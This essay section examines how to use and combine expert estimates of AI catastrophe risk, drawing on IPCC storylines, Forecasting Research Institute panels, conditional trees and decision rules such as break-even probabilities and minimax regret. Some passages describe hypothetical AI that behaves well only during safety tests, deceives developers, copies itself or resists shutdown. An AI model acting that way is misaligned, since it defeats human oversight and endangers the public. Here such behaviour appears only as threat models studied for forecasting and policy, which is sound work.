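Some decisions depend more on what the future will look like than on how probable it is. Harford retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's book *Scenarios* (1996) about a leading maker of mainframes, which are large central computers. Its planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, and Harford says the forecast might have been perfectly accurate. But the planners hadn't thought seriously about which machines would do the computing in the 1980s and 1990s, and much of it went to personal computers and game consoles, which the company didn't make.

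A p(doom) has the same gap. A health ministry that accepts Hubinger's 10% still doesn't know whether to stockpile protective equipment against an engineered disease, make sure hospitals can run without AI, or do neither because the danger lies elsewhere.

Storylines can fill that gap. In the IPCC's sixth assessment, a storyline is a plausible, internally consistent account of how events could unfold, with no probability attached. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes how the panel used storylines for low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, which could do great damage and whose probability is low or not well known.

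The main example was sea level rise, where the IPCC gave probabilities only for processes it understood with at least medium confidence. In the same key charts and tables, it showed separate, higher projections in which Antarctic ice shelves break up sooner than expected and the ice behind them becomes unstable, and marked these as low confidence. Planners could then check whether a coastal defence would survive the higher seas, or could be raised in time, without an estimate of how likely those seas were.

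An AI panel could do something similar, giving probabilities for next year's capabilities and a storyline for loss of control. For example, companies might hand most of their AI research to AI systems. The next generation might pass every safety test because it can recognise a test, and governments might come to depend on it for defence and payments. When people discovered that it was pursuing its own goals, they could not switch it off without shutting down hospitals and power stations. Officials could look for each step and intervene at that point. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly set out several routes to catastrophe and treat every step as a claim that needs its own evidence. They give no probability of extinction.

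The IPCC's term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" would not suit AI catastrophe. Irving puts the probability at about 50%, which is not low, and a minister who saw only the term would not learn that its definition includes unknown probabilities. "High-impact outcome of unknown likelihood" is clumsier but more accurate.

Detailed storylines can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less probable but may make it easier to imagine, and readers often treat what they can picture as likely. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports a case from 2002, when the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment asked consultants to imagine a worst-case abrupt change in the climate. They described a collapse of Atlantic currents around 2010, followed by wars over food and water and 400 million migrants by 2020, and acknowledged that they had pushed the limits of plausibility. After the report became public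 in 2004, newspapers treated it as a suppressed warning, and the Pentagon had to explain that it was a speculative study and not US policy. The exercise may still have been useful to the officials who commissioned it, because they knew they had asked for a worst case.

In 2023, the British government's Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which people misuse many moderately capable systems and one in which the technology disappoints. It presented them as futures to plan for, not predictions, and gave no probabilities. Some readers may well treat the five as equally likely, at 20% each, as climate modellers did with emissions scenarios in 2001. A rough statement of likelihood, such as "we consider this one much less likely than the others", would discourage that.

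### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The nearest AI equivalent to the IPCC's scenario-by-scenario projections comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about major risks, and tied some questions to scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

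A catastrophe meant much the same as in the 2022 tournament: AI directly causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years. A takeover that killed few people would not count. These were the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

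Two people who accept both columns can still have quite different totals, depending on how likely they think rapid progress is. If someone thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely, their figure for 2100 is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.

If they give rapid progress only a 10% chance, it is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%.

These sums are only illustrations. Progress could fall between the two scenarios, and anyone who gives that possibility some weight needs a figure for it too. The slow scenario also covers only the years to 2030, so progress might still speed up in the 2040s, and the 2% for 2100 presumably includes that risk.

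Another reason for caution is that the published figures are medians of a group, which don't combine the way one person's probabilities do. Imagine a panel of three experts who all think slow and rapid progress equally likely:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expert B | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| Expert C | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 10% |

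The medians for the two scenarios are the same as the real panel's, but the median overall figure is 10%, not 6%. There is a similar mismatch between the real panel's medians. Its median estimates without any condition on progress were 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the 2050 figures would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress and the 2100 figures a 37.5% chance, although both percentages are for the same event, rapid progress by 2030.

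The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

### Why the gap is not the effect of speed

The institute described its scenario questions as a way to partially identify the extra risk that rapid progress creates, and reported a fivefold increase in risk from the slow world to the rapid one. This does not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. The experts estimated how dangerous the world would be *if they learned* that progress had been rapid. That differs from how dangerous it would become if somebody *made* progress rapid, because the experts would also infer other things about the world from the speed of progress.

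Here is an imaginary world in which speed has no effect at all. AI developers either race one another or cooperate, with equal probability. If they race, there is a 90% chance of rapid progress, and if they cooperate, a 10% chance. The risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 11% with a race and 1% without one, however fast AI improves. An expert who learns that progress was rapid should be 90% sure that there was a race, and so should estimate

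0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%.

An expert who learns that progress was slow should estimate

0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

Those are exactly the median expert's figures. But in this world, if a government slowed progress by limiting the supply of chips while the race went on, the risk would stay at 11%. The panel's answers are equally consistent with a world in which speed causes all the harm.

The error could also run in the other direction. AI that people can control is easier to sell and build on, so progress might be rapid partly because control turned out to be easy. Rapid progress would then be a good sign for safety, and the gap between 2% and 10% would understate how much speed itself raises the risk.

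The panel's written reasons suggest that the effect is at least partly real. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. The survey doesn't show how much of the gap each consideration explains.

### Choosing a baseline for AI

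To estimate what a policy would achieve, a forecaster needs a baseline to compare it with. Climate modellers can describe a world without climate policy, though not exactly what would happen in it. A power station that captures none of its carbon sells the same electricity as one that does. A baseline without work on AI control is harder to describe, because an AI agent that ignores its instructions is a worse product, so developers try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster who imagines a world in which nobody works on control may have to imagine systems so unreliable that few people would use them, and that world might even be safer.

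Climate policy has a milder version of this problem. Solar power cuts emissions and is now profitable to build, but Hausfather and colleagues point out that it became cheap partly because governments funded research and subsidies for decades. Making AI useful overlaps much more with making it controllable than generating electricity does with capturing carbon.

But companies profit little from some safety work, such as delaying a release, letting outsiders test their models, or checking whether a system would betray its users years later when it had more power. One workable baseline therefore assumes that developers do only the safety work that is profitable. Another, modeled on the medium climate scenario, assumes that the laws and company commitments in force on a given date don't change. Both would be easier to interpret than Williams's "no regulation or slowdown", which doesn't specify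 what the companies do voluntarily.

Forecasters could also condition on named policies, such as a law that requires a licence to train the largest models. The policy has to be defined precisely enough to settle which events count. The expert panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because the models had already been released.

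Even when a forecast names a specific policy, comparing the probability of catastrophe with and without it doesn't necessarily show the policy's effect. Governments would be most likely to pass a licensing law after a frightening incident, so a forecaster who learns of the law should suspect that AI has turned out to be dangerous. The probability of catastrophe might then be higher with the law than without it, even if the law helps. Similarly, people in hospital die more often than people at home, mainly because they were ill to begin with.

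A forecaster can remove this effect by answering a different question: "Suppose a government tosses a coin next January to decide whether to pass this law. What is the risk by 2036 if the coin lands heads, and what is the risk if it lands tails?" The result of the toss is not evidence about how dangerous AI is, so any difference between the two answers has to come from the law. The forecaster would still average over everything that other governments and companies might do, since the government asking the question doesn't control them.

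Only one of the two answers could be scored, because the government will either pass the law or not. The same is true of the panel's figures for slow and rapid progress. By 2031 the institute should know roughly which scenario has happened and will have to discard the forecasts for the other.

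## Why informed people differ, and how to compare their numbers

Some of the spread in p(doom) figures disappears when everybody answers the same question, but much of it remains. Participants in the 2022 tournament all used the same definition of extinction and the same dates, and the AI experts' median for 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters'. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why by running an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

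### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute chose 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two subject experts), all of whom had put extinction by AI at under 1%. It then recruited 11 people it expected to say more than 10%, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

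Everybody estimated the probability of the same event, in which AI causes, by 2100, human extinction or a collapse after which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes an AI takeover that most people survive. One participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to such a takeover, so the lower number didn't reflect more optimism about the future. The question also didn't specify what governments would do, so each forecast depended on what the forecaster expected of them.

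| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human mental performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

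The groups' estimates barely converged, and argument was not the main reason they changed. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring. One sceptic doubled their estimate simply because most other people's were higher.

After the 2023 study, each side could list most of the other's best arguments. Some readers of the 2022 results had suspected that the superforecasters didn't know the arguments for AI risk, but that doesn't explain the 2023 results well. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary did point out one notable gap. The sceptics' account of the concerned group's view left out its argument that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

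The last two rows of the table suggest that much of the disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes very capable. Both groups expected machines to outdo people at most mental work this century. The sceptics thought that AI would still struggle with physical tasks, that a few important jobs would still need people, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. They put the chance of this last outcome at about 20%, while the concerned group put it at 4%.

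Estimates also depend on the period they cover. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When at least one of these happens because of AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
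| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within a thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a total risk of 30% for the median sceptic and 40% for the median concerned participant. So the sceptics did not think AI harmless, and several described their own estimates as worryingly high. But the 30% is not a p(doom), because it includes futures in which humanity survives and could recover. It also covers a period that nobody has a record of forecasting well. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30%, which can happen with group medians.

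### What would bring them closer

Staff and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and gave four questions about an hour each. Nearly all the questions would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe given a "yes", and the staff calculated the chance of catastrophe that a "no" would imply.

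An ideal crux is a question whose answer would end a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They differ only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so they will agree by 2030, when they know whether it happened.

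The real participants found nothing like that. The table shows the median chance each group gave to some of the events, and its median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 if each event happened. The groups' initial estimates of catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%.

| By 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | New estimate: sceptics | New estimate: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
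| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

The first row was the best crux for bringing the sides together. It concerns whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finds such abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael, whose estimates are 0.2% and 22.9%. If the testers find these abilities, Blake's estimate barely changes and Yael's rises to 30.5%, so the gap widens from 22.7 points to about 30. If they don't, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap narrows to about 19. When the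 two results are weighted by how likely the pair think each one is, the expected gap shrinks by about one point, or 5%. Most of the expected agreement comes from concerned people lowering their estimates if nothing happens.

The effect is small partly because someone at 0.1% can't think they have more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since their possible future estimates have to average 0.1%. The table also shows that the groups would respond to different news. The sceptics would change their estimates if superforecasters changed their minds, and the concerned group would if alignment researchers did, presumably because each group assumes that the people it trusts had a good reason. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate by more than nine-tenths but leave the median sceptic's unchanged.

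*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI agents at OpenAI solved a problem on that list, the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned did. People who cite the result as settling the argument about extinction, in either direction, are using evidence that both groups had expected to change their estimates very little.

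The participants also disagreed within their own camps about what some events would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would be more worried about AI, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their minds. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control very capable systems.

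We shouldn't rely too heavily on any of these numbers. The concerned group's median estimate if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030 was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour on nearly the same question. People also seem to be poor at predicting how their estimates will change. Concerned forecasters often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered them during the project because of policy.

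### What counts as evidence

Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everybody within decades, because humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. The concerned thought it was the claim that humans would keep their place beside something more intelligent, because so many large mammals had died out after humans arrived. The sceptics counted the steps that would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while the concerned counted the steps that would have to go right to avoid one. Both methods are prone to the multiple stage fallacy that Yudkowsky described.

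The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the institute's summary thought this might come from the position they were defending rather than a taste for theory, since people who expect a break from the past have to explain how it would happen and can't just point to what has happened before. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. That reply deserves some weight, but the superforecasters earned their records on short-range questions, and they had underestimated AI progress by more than the AI experts had.

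### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a wider group to find the sources of disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements but did not give probabilities, so the survey can't show how much any belief adds to a p(doom).

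The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Many respondents didn't fit clearly into either cluster. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

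Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Another idea was scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

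Field suggests that ignorance explains some of the scepticism. For example, a researcher who doesn't know about instrumental convergence may assume that a machine without a survival instinct won't resist being switched off. But a system can't achieve most goals while it is off, so it may have a reason to resist even without such an instinct. If Field is right, people who learned the arguments would raise their estimates.

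The link could equally run the other way, with belief leading people to the literature. People who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it than people who find it absurd, and some may make a career of it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the fellowship programme where Field did the study. They knew the terms from their work, and they strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated. A small group like that can produce a correlation across a whole sample. The correlation was also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated.

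In one experiment, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of which were warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. None had a statistically significant effect on people's views. This is only slight evidence against the view that ignorance explains the disagreement, because people learn little about a subject from a few minutes with an excerpt, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

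The adversarial collaboration is a stronger test. Its sceptics read the case for AI risk, questioned people who believed it, and hardly changed their minds. However, they had already heard many of the arguments in 2022 and remained sceptical, so the institute had in effect excluded anyone those arguments had persuaded. Ignorance probably explains little of the disagreement between people who have studied the question, but it may explain more among the many machine learning researchers who haven't. Researchers could test this by giving a proper course to a random half of a group of newcomers and comparing the two halves a year later.

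### Building a conditional tree

Cruxes are easier to compare when people generate them systematically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for doing this with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with today's estimate and branches at each event that would change it.

1. An interviewer asked for the person's probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100.
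2. The person thought of events that might happen by an early date, often 2030, that had at least a 10% chance and that would raise their estimate a lot. They picked the best one and gave a new estimate on the assumption that it had happened.
3. Still assuming that event, they did the same for a later date, such as 2050, and then for another, such as 2070.
4. Staff rewrote the events as 75 questions precise enough to settle.
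5. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. With these answers, and rankings by colleagues who knew the worried experts' views, the staff cut the list to about a dozen.
6. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, while 11 worried experts each answered a random selection.
7. For four of the best questions, the superforecasters judged all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no", with an estimate of extinction for each. This joined the separate questions into one tree.

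To rank the questions, the institute used the value of information, which it defined as how far a person expects the answer to change their belief. This measure depends only on beliefs, unlike the value of Sam's laboratory test, which was worth nearly £1 billion to him because of a decision it could affect.

Suppose Priya puts extinction by AI at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that, by 2030, an AI system will deceive its developers for months. If that happens she will go up to 30%, and if it doesn't she will drop to 5%. These are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Her estimate will move by 20 points with a probability of 20% and by 5 points with a probability of 80%, so the expected change is

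0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

Percentage points make a move from 0.1% to 1% look trivial, so the institute uses the logarithmic score instead. If someone moves from *q* to *p*, and *p* is right, the expected improvement in their score is

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

For Priya this is 0.154 after a "yes" and 0.017 after a "no". The value of the question is the average, weighted by her chances:

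0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017 ≈ 0.044.

Knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction would be worth 0.325 to her, so the question is worth about 14% of that maximum. An event that would raise her estimate from 10% to 90%, but that she gives a one-in-a-thousand chance, is worth only about 0.5% of it. Dramatic warning signs are often poor cruxes because they are so unlikely, though people should still watch for them.

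By this measure, the interview questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The most informative 2030 question for both groups was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or the internet. If that happened, the superforecasters' estimates would rise about 13-fold on average and the experts' would nearly double. Applied to the groups' average estimates of 0.25% and 16.8%, those increases give roughly 3% and 32%. The groups would then be closer in ratio, with the experts' figure about ten times the superforecasters' instead of about 67 times, but further apart in percentage points, with the gap growing from 17 to 29.

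McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on the rankings. For every question, at least one person thought the answer would tell them little or nothing, and the top 2030 question owed much of its rank to one person's high rating. The study also doesn't independently confirm the adversarial collaboration, because all eight of its superforecasters had taken part in that project and its 11 expert raters came from the list of candidates for it.

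### Combining several people's numbers

Suppose three people estimate the probability of the same catastrophe, by the same date and under the same conditions, at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. There are at least three common ways to combine their estimates.

The mean is (0.1% + 1% + 10%)/3 = 3.7%, most of which comes from the highest estimate. It is the right answer for someone who thinks that exactly one of the three estimates is correct and has no idea which. McCaslin and colleagues use the mean because a lone extreme answer in a small sample may represent a real faction in the wider population.

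The median is 1%. It doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are, so one careless or mischievous person can't move it much. This makes it a good summary when extreme answers are probably mistakes, but a bad one when the minority has noticed something the others missed.

The geometric mean of the odds gives equal weight to odds ten times higher and odds ten times lower. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% become odds of 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.111. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives odds of 0.0104, or a probability of about 1%. If all three people then see the same new evidence and update correctly, the result is the same whether they combine their estimates before or after updating, which isn't true of the arithmetic mean. Rosenberg and colleagues used this method to combine Blake's and Yael's chances for the METR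 question. They used odds instead of probabilities so that the combined chances of the event happening and not happening would add up to 100%. The method assumes that very small estimates are as carefully considered as large ones, and a single estimate of 0% makes the result 0% whatever the others believe.

The last row of the next table uses the 22 final estimates from the adversarial collaboration, which Rosenberg and colleagues list individually.

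| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 0%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0% |
| All 22 participants | about 12% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Whichever method they choose, people tend to overrate large groups. Averaging works because independent errors cancel, and people who read the same essays and trust the same colleagues make the same errors. If the errors of *n* people have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

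*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people who are equally good. A hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent people, and even at 0.1 they are worth about nine. Nobody has measured *r* for p(doom), but it is unlikely to be small. The concerned participants came largely through one foundation and the effective altruism movement, and many superforecasters know one another. Discussion raises the correlation further. The sceptic who doubled their estimate to match the crowd added little new information to the average.

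### One figure or several

The 2.2% median for all 22 participants lies between the most worried sceptic, at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%. It falls there because the institute invited 11 people from each side. Five more concerned participants with estimates above 10% would have raised it to 10%, and five more sceptics below 1% would have lowered it to 1%. Because the median depends so much on who was invited, it would be misleading to report 2.2% as the experts' estimate.

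It is therefore better to publish the separate estimates, with each side's main reasons, than to lead with a combined figure. The IPCC's practice of rating agreement as low when experts disagree is a useful precedent. For AI, the label should come with the numbers, because "low agreement" could describe estimates of 5% and 10% or estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

Showing two camps can suggest a split that may not exist. The institute recruited people from opposite ends and left out the middle, but AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given estimates across much of the range in between. Field's clusters are sets of beliefs that tend to go together, not two separate populations. A chart of every individual estimate would show whether they form two groups.

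The best objection is that somebody who has to act needs one number, and that if experts don't combine their estimates a journalist will. But separate figures let readers do the combining themselves. An official who gives the concerned camp a 30% chance of being right and the sceptics 70% can work out

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.12% ≈ 6%,

and a colleague who trusts the sceptics more can change the weights.

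## When the number changes a decision

The official who weighed the two camps and arrived at 6% still needs to know how much an action would change that risk and what it would cost. One person might put the chance of catastrophe at 95% and believe that no safety measure would help, while another puts it at 4% and thinks a certain measure would halve it. The second person has more reason to pay for the measure, despite the lower estimate.

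A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gave the example of astronomers finding a large asteroid heading for Earth. If people were sure to divert it, the chance of extinction would be about 0%, but the mission's value would still be how much it lowered the risk compared with no mission.

### Break-even probabilities

Here is an invented case. An AI catastrophe would cost 100 units, and its probability is *p* if nobody does anything about it. A government can do nothing, or it can require safeguards, which cost 0.5 and halve the risk. It can also halt the development of the most capable systems. That costs 10, mostly in benefits that people would have to do without, and removes 90% of the risk. The expected cost of each option is its price plus 100 times whatever risk remains:

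- do nothing: 100*p*
- safeguards: 0.5 + 50*p*
- halt: 10 + 10*p*

| Risk if nobody acts | Do nothing | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **0.1** | 0.55 | 10.01 |
| 2% | 2 | **1.5** | 10.2 |
| 5% | 5 | **3** | 10.5 |
| 20% | 20 | **10.5** | 12 |
| 50% | 50 | 25.5 | **15** |

Safeguards are better than doing nothing when 50*p* is more than 0.5, that is, when the risk is above 1%. The halt is better than safeguards when 40*p* is more than 9.5, that is, when the risk is above 23.75%. At each of these break-even probabilities, two options have the same expected cost. Safeguards are the best choice between them.

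People who put the risk at 2% and 20% can therefore act without settling their dispute, because both estimates are above the break-even point of 1%. If the estimates are 0.1% and 5%, the two sides need to agree on whether the risk is above or below 1%, but not on a number. That is a much easier question than the one the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and worried experts argued about for eight weeks.

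The options people compare also matter. At any risk above about 11%, the halt is better than doing nothing. At 15%, a campaigner could truthfully say that the halt (11.5) beats doing nothing (15) and leave out that safeguards (8) beat both.

These results assume that safeguards halve the risk. If safeguards removed only a tenth of it, they would be worth adopting only above 5%, and a halt would become the better choice at about 12%. The person at 2% would then do nothing and the person at 20% would want a halt, so their disagreement would affect the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on AI development would raise the risk, and someone who thinks the same of a halt won't want one at any value of *p*. Forecasters have spent years on *p* and far less time on how much safeguards or a halt would change the risk, which matters just as much.

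Sometimes the size of the estimate doesn't affect the decision. A measure that cuts the risk by two percentage points, whatever the starting level, is worth as much to someone who estimates the risk at 5% as to someone who estimates it at 60%.

### Starting from the options

Finding a break-even probability reverses the usual order of agreeing on a probability and then choosing. People first compare the options and ask which probabilities would change the choice. Climate planners have developed similar methods for deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the models or the probabilities. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* calls the usual order "predict-then-act" and says it can reward advisers for sounding more confident than their evidence allows.

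The best-known alternative is robust decision making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts use computer models to test one or more proposed plans in a large number of possible futures, then look for common features among the futures where a plan fails. The planners revise the plan to cope with those futures, and the analysts test it again. Any estimate of how probable those futures are usually comes at the end, when a choice between plans depends on it.

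The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used the method to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning in the Colorado River Basin* (2022) describes the river's future as deeply uncertain because the drought had been unexpectedly long and severe, projections of flow and demand varied widely, and the many people with a stake in the river had different priorities. The analysts combined flow records, reconstructions of the ancient climate and climate projections with scenarios of demand to produce 23,508 futures. They found that existing management was likely to fail the downstream states if the river's flow averaged less than about 18.5 cubic kilometres a year overall and less than 16 during an eight-year drought.

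The planners then drew up packages of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In the simulations, managers began the next measure in the package whenever reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a set threshold, so nobody had to agree first on how likely a drier climate was.

Officials could similarly ask in which futures AI safeguards would fail. A system might recognise safety tests and behave well only during them, a company beyond the law's reach might build the same system without safeguards, or thieves might copy a model. Each failure suggests a revision, such as monitoring systems in ordinary use, a treaty or better security, and officials can identify these revisions without a p(doom). But the Colorado planners had a working model of the river, whereas nobody has a tested model of AI takeover. Officials would have to imagine the failures and might overlook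 an important one.

### Minimax regret

A government still has to choose between plans that do well in different futures. One rule for choosing without probabilities is minimax regret. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that future. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policy, using 100 differently structured models from published research. It assigns probabilities to uncertain quantities within each model but not to the models themselves. As the title suggests, choosing policies this way favours faster cuts in emissions. This approach might suit AI, where forecasters have some grounds for assigning probabilities to next year's capabilities but very few for weighing Carlsmith's view of human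 control against the superforecasters'.

In the invented case, the government can treat each estimate it considers plausible as a possible true level of risk. An option's largest regret always occurs at one end of the range of these estimates, so the government needs to check only the two ends.

| Option | Largest regret, estimates from 0.1% to 20% | Largest regret, estimates from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
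| Do nothing | 9.5 | 35 |
| Safeguards | **0.45** | 10.5 |
| Halt | 9.91 | **9.91** |

If the government considers estimates from 0.1% to 20%, it should choose safeguards, which the rule favors by a wide margin. It can reject the halt without the rule, because the halt is always worse than safeguards below 23.75%. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that a decision-maker should first discard any dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They add that no method of choosing among the remaining options is best in every situation, and that a method can at most be reasonable.

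If the range reaches 50%, the government should narrowly prefer the halt. The rule favors a halt once the highest estimate passes about 48.5%, so whether a government following it would stop the development of advanced AI depends on whether it takes Irving's 50% seriously. Dominitz and Manski point out that the decision-maker has to specify the possible states of the world before starting. The government therefore still has to judge which estimates are plausible when it sets the ends of the range.

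A government might try to avoid that judgment by including every published estimate. Yampolskiy's 99.99% would then raise the largest regret of safeguards to about 30.5, and the halt would be the clear choice. Anyone could influence policy by publishing a more extreme figure. The government therefore needs reasons for excluding some estimates, and those reasons must come from the kind of evidence and argument that people already dispute. Still, deciding whether 50% is unreasonable is easier than deciding between 5% and 15%.

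*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes minimax regret as less conservative than the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In the invented case, a government that follows the worst-case rule considers only the highest estimate, because that is always the worst case. It calls a halt once that estimate passes 23.75%, about half the figure at which it would halt under minimax regret.

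A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option is rejected. Suppose the highest estimate the government considers is 45%. The largest regret is 8.5 for safeguards and 9.91 for the halt, so the government chooses safeguards. Now a minister proposes a complete ban that costs 12 and removes all the risk. At 45% the ban would be the best option, which raises the largest regret of safeguards to 11. The largest regret is 11.9 for the ban and still 9.91 for the halt, so the government rejects the ban but switches from safeguards to the halt.

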